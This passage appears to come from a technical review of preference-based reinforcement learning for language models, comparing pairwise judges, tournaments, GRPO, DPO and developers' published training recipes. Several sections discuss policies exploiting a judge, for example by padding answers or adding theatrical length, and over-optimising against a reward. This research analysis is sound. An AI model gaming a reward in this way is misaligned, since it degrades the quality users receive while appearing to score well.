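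A judge's scoring standard can also vary between prompts. *UniCreative* (2026), which trains models for creative writing, points out that a score of 8 out of 10 is ambiguous without a fixed reference. This is a weaker argument against GRPO than against PPO. If a judge scores every poem too high and every essay too low, GRPO removes the difference when it subtracts the group's average, whereas PPO's value model has to learn it.

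*UniCreative* also argues that comparisons reduce reward exploitation, such as padding answers to please the judge. Whether they do depends on what each answer is compared with. Win rates against a fixed reference answer level off, so a policy that already wins has little to gain from further exploitation. When answers in a group are compared with each other, one always wins, so a judge that favours length still gives the highest reward to the longest answer, even if all of them are long.

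### Anchors and tournaments

A group of G outputs contains G(G − 1)/2 pairs. For 16 outputs, that is 120 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders takes 240 judge calls per prompt at each training step. The table shows how much other designs reduce this number.

| Design | Comparisons for 16 outputs | Judge calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 120 | 240 |
| Every output against one anchor | 15 | 30 |
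| Single elimination, random draw | 15 | 30 |
| Anchor, then seeded elimination | 30 | 60 |
| Eight separate pairs | 8 | 16 |

In *ArenaRL*, the policy generates the anchor by always choosing the most probable next token. The judge compares each of the other outputs with the anchor and scores both texts. This takes little computation, but two outputs that both beat the anchor are never compared directly, so their order depends on scores from separate comparisons. *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier system for creative writing, uses a sampled member of the group as a temporary reference and, according to the Alibaba team, records only whether each output wins or loses. If the reference is the best output, all the others lose and the verdicts do not distinguish between them.

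A single-elimination tournament compares more of the strong outputs with one another, but its results depend on the draw. With 16 outputs, a random draw and a judge who never errs, the second-best output reaches the final only 53 per cent of the time, because otherwise it meets the best one earlier. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the anchor comparisons to seed the draw, pairing the strongest output with the weakest. They then rank outputs by the round they reach, and use average scores to order those that lose in the same round. In their tests, this gave advantages almost as accurate as those from comparing all pairs, and the trained agents did better at travel planning, research and writing than agents trained with GRPO.

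*ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same tournament and gives an output of rank k, counting from 0 for the best, a reward of

1 − k/(N − 1)

where N is the size of the group. It then passes the resulting advantage down to parts of the agent's work, since a rank for a whole report does not show which step earned it.

### ByteDance's fixed reference

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) compared each output with a stored reference answer instead of with the other outputs in its group. They trained a judge model at ByteDance on 261,760 human comparisons. The judge takes two answers and outputs yes or no to whether one is better. The policy's reward is the estimated probability that its output beats the reference, averaged over both orders of presenting the two answers.

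The pairwise judge agreed with human labels 69.5 per cent of the time on familiar data and 74.4 per cent on unfamiliar prompts, compared with 65.8 and 70.9 per cent for an ordinary reward model. On RewardBench the two were about equal. The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter model with PPO, using each kind of reward.

| Test | PPO, ordinary reward model | PPO, pairwise reward |
|---|---|---|
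| ByteDance's internal tests, overall | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Reasoning with unfamiliar rules (KOR-Bench) | 50.2 | 54.2 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 52.1 | 55.1 |
| Instructions a program can check (IFEval) | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 82.5 | 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 47.4 | 45.9 |

The average gain across all eight public benchmarks was about 1.1 points. These tests have answers that can be checked, so the policy could not have raised its scores just by learning what a model judge prefers. That also makes them weak evidence about open-ended writing. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from a more accurate judge and how much came from a reward that levels off once the policy beats the reference.

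The choice of reference answer also affected the results. In experiments on a smaller model, the team had the starting model write several answers to each prompt and used an ordinary reward model to pick one as the reference. Using the best of 30 led to an overall score of 41.7, compared with 39.2 for a single random answer. Even the worst of five led to 40.1. Xu and colleagues attribute this to consistency. Random references are strong on some prompts and weak on others, so the same win rate means different things on different prompts. A fixed reference can therefore bring back the drift between prompts that comparisons were supposed to remove. The best of 50 did slightly worse than the best of 30, probably because the reward model's highest scores are less reliable.

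### Tournaments for research reports

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write reports, and tested it on Deep Research Bench. The model wrote eight reports for each prompt, and a larger Qwen model judged them against five to seven criteria that GPT-4o had written for that prompt.

In the simplest version, the eight reports meet in pairs and the winners advance until one is left, which takes seven calls to the judge. Each win earns a point, so the champion has three points, the losing finalist two and the losing semi-finalists one each. The system shuffles the reports and repeats the tournament, adds up the points, and rescales them to run from 0 to 1 within the group. In a second version, the judge compares four reports at once and two advance. All versions add a reward for following the required format and train the generator with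 GRPO.

The baselines used the same policy, judge and training data. In some, the judge gave each report one overall score, and in others it scored each criterion separately. GDPO also uses separate scores but normalises the scores for each criterion on their own before combining them.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Score after 600 steps | Score after 1,100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 32.1 | 32.1 |
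| One overall score, GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Score per criterion, GRPO | 40–56 | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| Score per criterion, GDPO | 40–56 | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament of pairs, 2 repeats | 14 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Tournament of pairs, 3 repeats | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Tournament of pairs, 4 repeats | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Tournament of fours, 8 repeats | 24 | 41.2 | 55.1 |

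The policy trained on one overall score improved and then lost all its gains, while policies trained on either kind of comparison kept improving in most settings. This strongly supports comparisons over a single overall score. The evidence against scoring reports separately in general is weaker, because GDPO matched the all-pairs method by the end of training without comparing any reports.

The tournament's lead over comparing all pairs is also less certain than the best results suggest. The best tournament finished 4.4 points above GDPO, but Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament settings and ran each one once. The ten settings averaged 51.8 at 1,100 steps, about a point above GDPO and all pairs. Repeating the tournament of pairs three times gave the best score at 600 steps but one of the worst at 1,100, so a developer would struggle to choose the setting in advance.

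The same Qwen model supplied the rewards and the scores in the table. To check whether the policies had merely learned to match that model's preferences, Yang and colleagues had a newer Qwen model score the policies from step 600. Tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for the policy trained on all pairs and at most 33.5 for policies trained on separate scores. The order therefore stayed the same with the new judge, though two models from one family may share some biases. The gaps were much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, a medical test, where the tournament policies scored 51.1 to 52.5, the all-pairs policy 51.7, and the best policy trained on separate scores 50.6.

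Comparing reports took much longer than scoring them separately. Runs with separate scores took about 11 hours on average, compared with 68 for three repeats of the tournament and 89 for comparing all pairs. A single tournament needed fewer judge calls than scoring each report once, but still took 60 hours, because each call has to cover at least two long reports and each round can start only after the previous one has finished.

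### Separate pairs in role-play

*Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the design with the fewest judge calls in the cost table. The researchers trained three small Qwen models to answer in the voice of a given character. The system splits eight responses into four random pairs, and the judge compares each pair in both orders. This takes eight calls, the same number as scoring every response once. If the verdict changes with the order, the system drops the pair from training. Winners get a positive reward, reduced for long answers, and losers get a negative one.

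Each response can also earn a reward for differing in meaning from the others in its group. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, and the extra reward partly countered this. On the 3-billion-parameter model, responses to the same prompt formed 3.3 clusters of meaning before training, 2.0 after GRPO and 2.3 after the new method.

For the effect of the comparisons alone, the most useful version is the one without the diversity reward.

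| Training, 3-billion-parameter model | Style of the character (0–5) | Knowledge of the character (0–5) | General answer quality (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 4.20 | 3.11 |
| GRPO on separate scores | 4.88 | 4.79 | 2.51 |
| Comparisons, no diversity reward | 4.97 | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Comparisons and diversity reward | 4.99 | 4.93 | 2.60 |

Comparisons improved style and knowledge scores by about a tenth of a point over GRPO. There was little room for more, since GRPO already scored close to the maximum of 5, and it has hardly any differences to learn from when most responses get the same top score. The gain over GRPO was larger for general quality, although all three kinds of training lowered general quality.

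Cao and colleagues also replaced the comparisons with separate scores while keeping the diversity reward, and the style score fell to 4.22. They take this as evidence that comparisons are critical. But GRPO reached 4.88 with separate scores and no diversity reward, so it is more likely that the diversity reward overwhelmed the separate scores.

In one of their published examples, the models played the Tang dynasty poet Li Bai and were asked what brings warmth and comfort. The GRPO model answered in one line. The model trained on comparisons gave a long speech with stage directions, raising a cup to the moon and repeating that the listener is spring. The judge may have been rewarding better role-play, but the speech is also longer and more theatrical, even though the training penalised length.

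### Several scores for each text

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) used the General Preference Model, the vector-based model described earlier. The model processes each text separately, so eight outputs need only eight passes. Simple arithmetic on the vectors then gives the result of every comparison.

Their version splits each vector into three parts, meant to capture different aspects of quality, such as helpfulness or accuracy. For each part, the system averages an output's results against the rest of its group and normalises them as GRPO would. It then adds the three advantages. Suppose an output gains 1 unit on one part by being wordier and loses 0.6 on each of the other two. Its total falls by 0.2, so the update makes it less probable. If a single score responded mainly to wordiness, the same output would become more probable.

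Starting from Llama 3 8B, the method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 after three passes through the prompts. GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on the same preference data reached 41.9 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo judged this test but was not used in the training reward. The method also led on three other tests and wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,600 tokens against 1,893.

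| Version, third pass | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward | 41.9% |
| General Preference Model with one part | 44.2% |
| Three parts, normalised together | 52.3% |
| Three parts, without the drift controller | 52.8% |
| Full method | 56.5% |

With only one part, the method is equivalent to GRPO on a scalar reward, and the win rate rises by just 2.3 points. Most of the improvement came from having several parts, normalising each one separately, and using a controller that detects when one part starts to dominate. GDPO also normalises its criteria separately, and it did far better than GRPO in the experiment on research reports. Both results suggest that some of the improvement credited to comparisons comes from keeping different aspects of quality apart, which separate scores can also do.

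The method did not remove over-optimisation by itself. Without the controller, the win rate peaked at 55.9 per cent after two passes and fell to 47.8 after five. The controller detects when one part accounts for a growing share of the variation between outputs, then lowers that part's weight and strengthens the KL penalty. With the controller, the win rate stayed near 56.5. GRPO peaked before the third pass, so the 14.6-point gap is larger than the difference between the two methods at their best.

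The lead over direct preference training also depended on the model. SimPO, a direct method without a reference policy, reached 44.7 per cent when starting from the same Llama model. With Gemma 2 9B, Umer and colleagues reached 74.3 per cent, 1.9 points above a published SimPO result that had used fresh outputs labelled by a reward model.

### Ranks without pairwise judging

A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and use only the order of its scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the best output in a group an advantage of 2 and the worst −2, and spaces the rest evenly between them. This requires no pairwise verdicts and no more scoring than GRPO.

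Suppose four outputs score 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.61, 0.58, 0.55 and −1.73, so the update mainly discourages the bad one. GOPO gives them 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. It separates the three good outputs and makes the third less probable, even though it scores only 0.02 below the best. This separation helps if differences of 0.01 reflect real quality and does harm if they are noise.

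Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with GRPO on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5 judged outputs from the same point in training. For the largest model, GOPO won between 52 and 61 per cent of comparisons on summaries and between 46 and 59 per cent in chat. GOPO reached GRPO's highest reward on held-out prompts in about half as many steps.

Part of that speed probably comes from larger updates. With eight outputs, GOPO's advantages have a mean square of 1.71, compared with 1 for GRPO, so they are about 31 per cent larger. This acts much like a higher learning rate, and Choi and colleagues prove that gradient noise grows accordingly. They also found that GOPO moved away from the starting policy faster. They used the same learning rate for both methods, so their results do not show how GRPO would have done with equally large updates.

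### What sways a judge that compares

The ByteDance judge's accuracy on unfamiliar prompts was 74.4 per cent with the answers in one order and 70.5 per cent in the other, although its training penalised inconsistent verdicts. Most of these systems try to cancel this position bias. ByteDance averages over the two orders, the Alibaba team adds the scores from both, and Cao and colleagues discard contradictory verdicts. Yang and colleagues only shuffle the reports, which requires fewer calls but makes each verdict noisier.

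Discarding contradictory verdicts means that the policy learns mainly from obvious differences, because a verdict is most likely to depend on the order in which two texts are presented when they are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor suspected that obvious differences teach only superficial signs of quality.

Position bias does limited damage to training because a policy has no control over where its text appears. If the order is random, the bias adds noise but does not favour any particular kind of writing. A judge's preference for length, confidence or elaborate formatting is more dangerous because the policy can learn to satisfy it. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct this kind of preference, since it doesn't depend on position.

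Comparisons may make this problem worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues gave weaker answers distracting features that model judges favour. This reversed about 35 per cent of pairwise preferences but only 9 per cent of those derived from separate scores. The finding conflicts with *UniCreative*'s claim that comparisons reduce exploitation. A likely reason is that comparisons are more sensitive to small differences of every kind, so they can separate answers with similar scores but can also reward superficial features. A judge scoring two similar answers may give both an 8, while one that has to pick a winner may decide by tone or layout.

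Umer and colleagues ran each of two older iterative methods, SPPO and GPO, with a Bradley-Terry reward model and with the General Preference Model. Switching to the General Preference Model increased the average length of SPPO's answers from 1,948 to 2,385 tokens and GPO's from 1,969 to 3,249, while length-controlled win rates fell by 3.1 and 1.4 points respectively. The General Preference Model does not read two texts together, so these results don't test a judge that does, but they show that modelling preferences between pairs does not protect against padding.

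The tests may also favour these systems. Umer and colleagues' main result and most of Choi and colleagues' come from model judges that choose between two answers, and Bansal and colleagues found that such tests can favour systems trained on comparisons. Yang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues also relied on automatic judges, so the evidence that these methods improve open-ended writing depends on model judgments. A more convincing experiment would give both kinds of reward the same number of judge calls, normalise each criterion separately for both, and ask people to rate and compare the results.

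## What model developers report using

Companies and research institutes often publish technical reports on how they trained the large language models they release. These reports show which methods developers chose for large models on real budgets. The evidence is observational, though, because a developer seldom trains the same model both ways.

### From PPO to DPO

InstructGPT set the early pattern in 2022 by training a reward model on human rankings, then using PPO to train the language model against it. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests.

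For Llama 2 in 2023, Meta used reward models and PPO, and trained the reward models to separate the scores of two answers by a wider margin when one was strongly preferred. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained the policy with DPO. Its researchers also tried PPO but reported that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

Although Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO, it still used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled answers for fine-tuning. It also repeated the whole process over six rounds, collecting new human comparisons of recent models' answers. This was closer to iterative DPO than to training on an old, fixed dataset, so its success is only weak evidence for purely offline training.

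### DPO before reinforcement learning

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its Olmo models and their scores after each training stage, which makes them unusually informative. For the models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a model judge labelled pairs of answers from a pool of other models. Ai2 trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, then ran reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer.

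*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same order of stages for two kinds of model, one that reasons at length before answering and one that answers directly. For the reasoning models, Ai2 built preference pairs from 200,000 prompts without having anyone judge the answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred answer to each prompt, and Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model, wrote the rejected one. Ai2 did this partly because the earlier approach needs answers from many different models, and few open models show their reasoning.

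The contrast between the answers in each pair mattered. Ai2 started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. Fine-tuning it further on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. This result shows that a pairwise loss can teach a model to reason better, but it is not evidence about learning from human preferences, because the labels always favoured the larger model's answer.

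Ai2 also tested each stage with and without the other. The table shows the average score across ten benchmarks and the scores on three of them, which test programming, competition mathematics, and following instructions that a program can check.

| Training after fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | Average | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1 | 67.8 | 57.6 | 77.9 |
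| DPO | 72.7 | 75.1 | 62.7 | 75.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 70.7 | 62.4 | 82.8 |
| DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 73.4 | 64.2 | 82.3 |

Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points on its own and 1.4 after DPO. The gains from the two stages nearly add up, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from each. Reinforcement learning after DPO gave a higher final average but a slightly smaller improvement, although Ai2 describes the improvement as greater. Ai2 estimates that retesting a finished model would shift its average by only about 0.2 points. But each row comes from a single training run, so some of the differences could still be luck.

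DPO did better than reinforcement learning at programming, even though programs could be run against test cases during reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the DPO pairs contained answers from a stronger model.

### What happened to chat

Ai2's larger reasoning model shows what each stage favours. AlpacaEval 2 measures chat quality, and IFBench checks whether answers obey precise instructions.

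| Stage, 32 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 69.1 | 66.2 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 70.7 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | 72.5 | 47.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | 78.1 | 68.1 |

Reinforcement learning eventually doubled the IFBench score but erased all of DPO's gains in chat. The 32-billion-parameter model that answers directly also lost ground in chat, rising from 42.2 to 69.7 with DPO and then falling to 59.8 with reinforcement learning. The smaller reasoning model instead gained 1.5 points.

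Several things could explain the drop in chat scores. Only about a fifth of the prompts for reinforcement learning were general chat. Qwen3 32B scored each answer to these prompts from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing it with a reference answer. Qwen3's scores may have been a poor measure of chat quality, or training on the other prompts may have made the model worse at chat. Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty, which would have discouraged the policy from moving away from the model that DPO had produced. Ai2 found that this caused no over-optimisation, but its experiments do not show whether a penalty would have protected the chat scores.

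Chat scores from a judge seemed to help in a smaller test. When Ai2 trained only on instructions that a program can check, AlpacaEval scores fell as the model got better at following instructions. Training on the full mix of tasks kept both AlpacaEval scores and instruction following high.

### DPO as the last stage

The French company Mistral trains the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026) with reinforcement learning, then uses online DPO to bring them closer to users' preferences and improve their conversation. During online DPO, the model being trained writes new answers, the system removes the reasoning, and a reward model scores only the final answers. Mistral uses nearly the same procedure for its models that answer directly.

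The same combination of fresh pairs and a separate reward model did best in Zhang, Zhou and Cai's experiment with a small model. Running online DPO last could avoid the loss of chat quality that Ai2 saw, although Mistral does not give this as its reason for that order.

### NVIDIA's ring of comparisons

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a recipe in which NVIDIA runs reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, then on human preferences, then on checkable tasks again. The recipe does not use DPO.

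For the middle stage, NVIDIA trained a large Qwen3 model as a judge, using synthetic safety examples, its own HelpSteer3 collection, and some of the Chatbot Arena votes. The judge reads two answers, writes out their strengths and weaknesses, rates each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and gives a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). NVIDIA trained it with GRPO, reducing the reward for each point by which its ratings or ranking score differed from the recorded ones.

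NVIDIA chose this kind of judge over a Bradley-Terry reward model because other teams had found that such judges generalise better, which lowers the risk of reward hacking. That finding supports changing how the reward is computed, but not switching to DPO, which fits the same Bradley-Terry formula.

The policy generates 16 answers to each prompt. NVIDIA arranges them in a ring and compares each one only with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Each answer appears first in one comparison and second in the other, which offsets position bias. An answer's reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings.

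The ranking score matters only when the two ratings are equal. If the judge gives both answers a 4 and a ranking score of 3, slightly favouring the first, the formula changes their ratings to 4.5 and 3.5. So although the judge is always given two answers together, the policy learns mostly from ratings, which keep some information about how much better one answer is than the other.

During this stage the model's reasoning grew much longer, although the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA therefore gave a bonus to answers that were shorter than the others to the same prompt, and an extra bonus to the shortest answer if its quality was among the best. This cut length by 30 per cent without reducing accuracy.

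NVIDIA said that comparing all pairs of responses took too much computation to be practical for large groups. Three months later, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared every pair with the same kind of judge to get a better training signal.

### Models that judge themselves

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, acted as its own judge on open-ended tasks, ranking its answers by comparing them in pairs against rubrics, which are written lists of what a good answer should do. Moonshot kept training the judge with results from checkable tasks so that it would stay accurate as the policy changed.

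For the next model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot used a rule-based reward wherever answers could be checked. For general tasks it used generative reward models, which are models that judge by writing out an assessment. Moonshot wanted detailed judgements of qualities such as relevance and the right level of detail, and it used several rubrics to make any one of them harder to exploit. The policy update resembles GRPO's.

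Moonshot also applied these judges to coding and search agents, in addition to the checkable rewards. A program can test whether code works, but users also care whether the result looks good and fits what they asked for, so a single task can have both checkable and open-ended parts. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a later model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, for which reinforcement learning was again central to this phase of training.

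DeepSeek went furthest in replacing the traditional reward model, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes as needing a lot of human labelling. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to grade and write together. DeepSeek reports better results with only a small, varied set of human labels, because the model can use its own reasoning when grading.

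DeepSeek describes this as doing without scalar reward models. It dropped the separate network fitted to human comparisons, but the policy still learns from scalar rewards, which the judge supplies. A model that judges itself could miss the kinds of errors it tends to make, and the rubrics and human labels are the main protection against that.

DeepSeek used GRPO only to train specialist models, each for one domain. It then combined them into a single model by on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. This step replaced a final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. It needs neither comparisons nor rewards because the specialists' probabilities give the model a signal for every token.

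### Stages more than rivals

| Model | Order after fine-tuning | Feedback on open-ended answers | Policy update uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, reasoning | DPO, then reinforcement learning | Pairs from a strong and a weak model, then a judge's scores | Pairs, then scores |
| Ministral 3, reasoning | Reinforcement learning, then online DPO | Reward model's scores | Pairs |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, preferences, then checkable tasks | Judge that reads two answers and rates both | Scores |
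| Kimi K2.5 | Reinforcement learning | Generative reward models | Scores |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Reinforcement learning of specialists, then distillation | The model's own assessments | Scores |

All five developers use reinforcement learning, and none replaces it with DPO. Where DPO appears, it is a separate training stage. Meta faced a choice between the two in 2024, and checkable rewards are a likely reason for the difference. When a program can grade the answer, there is no reward model to train or exploit, so DPO loses its main advantage, which is not needing one.

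Developers still use pairwise comparisons mainly where no program can grade the answer, and often only within the judge model. NVIDIA's judge compares answers in pairs, as Kimi K2 did, but both developers turn the results into rewards for reinforcement learning.

### Cost, shared parts and missing failures

Developers also choose methods for reasons unrelated to quality. Thinking Machines tells its customers that DPO is simpler and cheaper, and that a reward model with reinforcement learning is more flexible. How much cheaper DPO is depends on the developer's software. Reinforcement learning for Ai2's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model first took about 15 days. After Ai2's engineers rewrote the system, a repeat of the run took six days and produced a model that performed about as well. For Ai2's larger model, 20 machines generated answers while eight did the training. A team without such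 a system might reasonably prefer DPO even if it expected DPO to produce a slightly worse model.

Ai2 used its small model to choose the mix of tasks for reinforcement learning, then reused that mix for the large model because it did not have the budget to repeat the tests. It stopped the longer run after 2,300 steps, when computing time ran out, although scores were still rising.

DeepSeek argues that the choice of algorithm now matters much less than the data. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a standard recipe of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and attributes essentially all of its gains to better tasks and training environments. But DeepSeek kept the algorithm fixed, so the gains could hardly have come from anything else. Ivison and colleagues' experiments are better evidence for the claim because they varied both the dataset and the algorithm.

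Agreement among developers is also weaker evidence because they borrow from one another. Ai2 used Qwen3 models to write its DPO pairs and to score chat answers, and NVIDIA built its judge from another Qwen3 model. Most of the developers also started from GRPO or a similar method. If Qwen3 has a bias towards a certain style of answer, several of these recipes may share it.

Most developers describe only the methods they kept, so a method's absence from a report could mean that it failed or that nobody tried it. Ai2 does mention a few attempts that did not improve its models, including rewards for solving puzzles and for controlling length.

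The largest gap in the published evidence is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report far more about how their leading closed models perform than about how they train them. The shift towards using models as judges and training in successive stages is therefore well documented only for open-weight models, and the strongest systems may use other methods.
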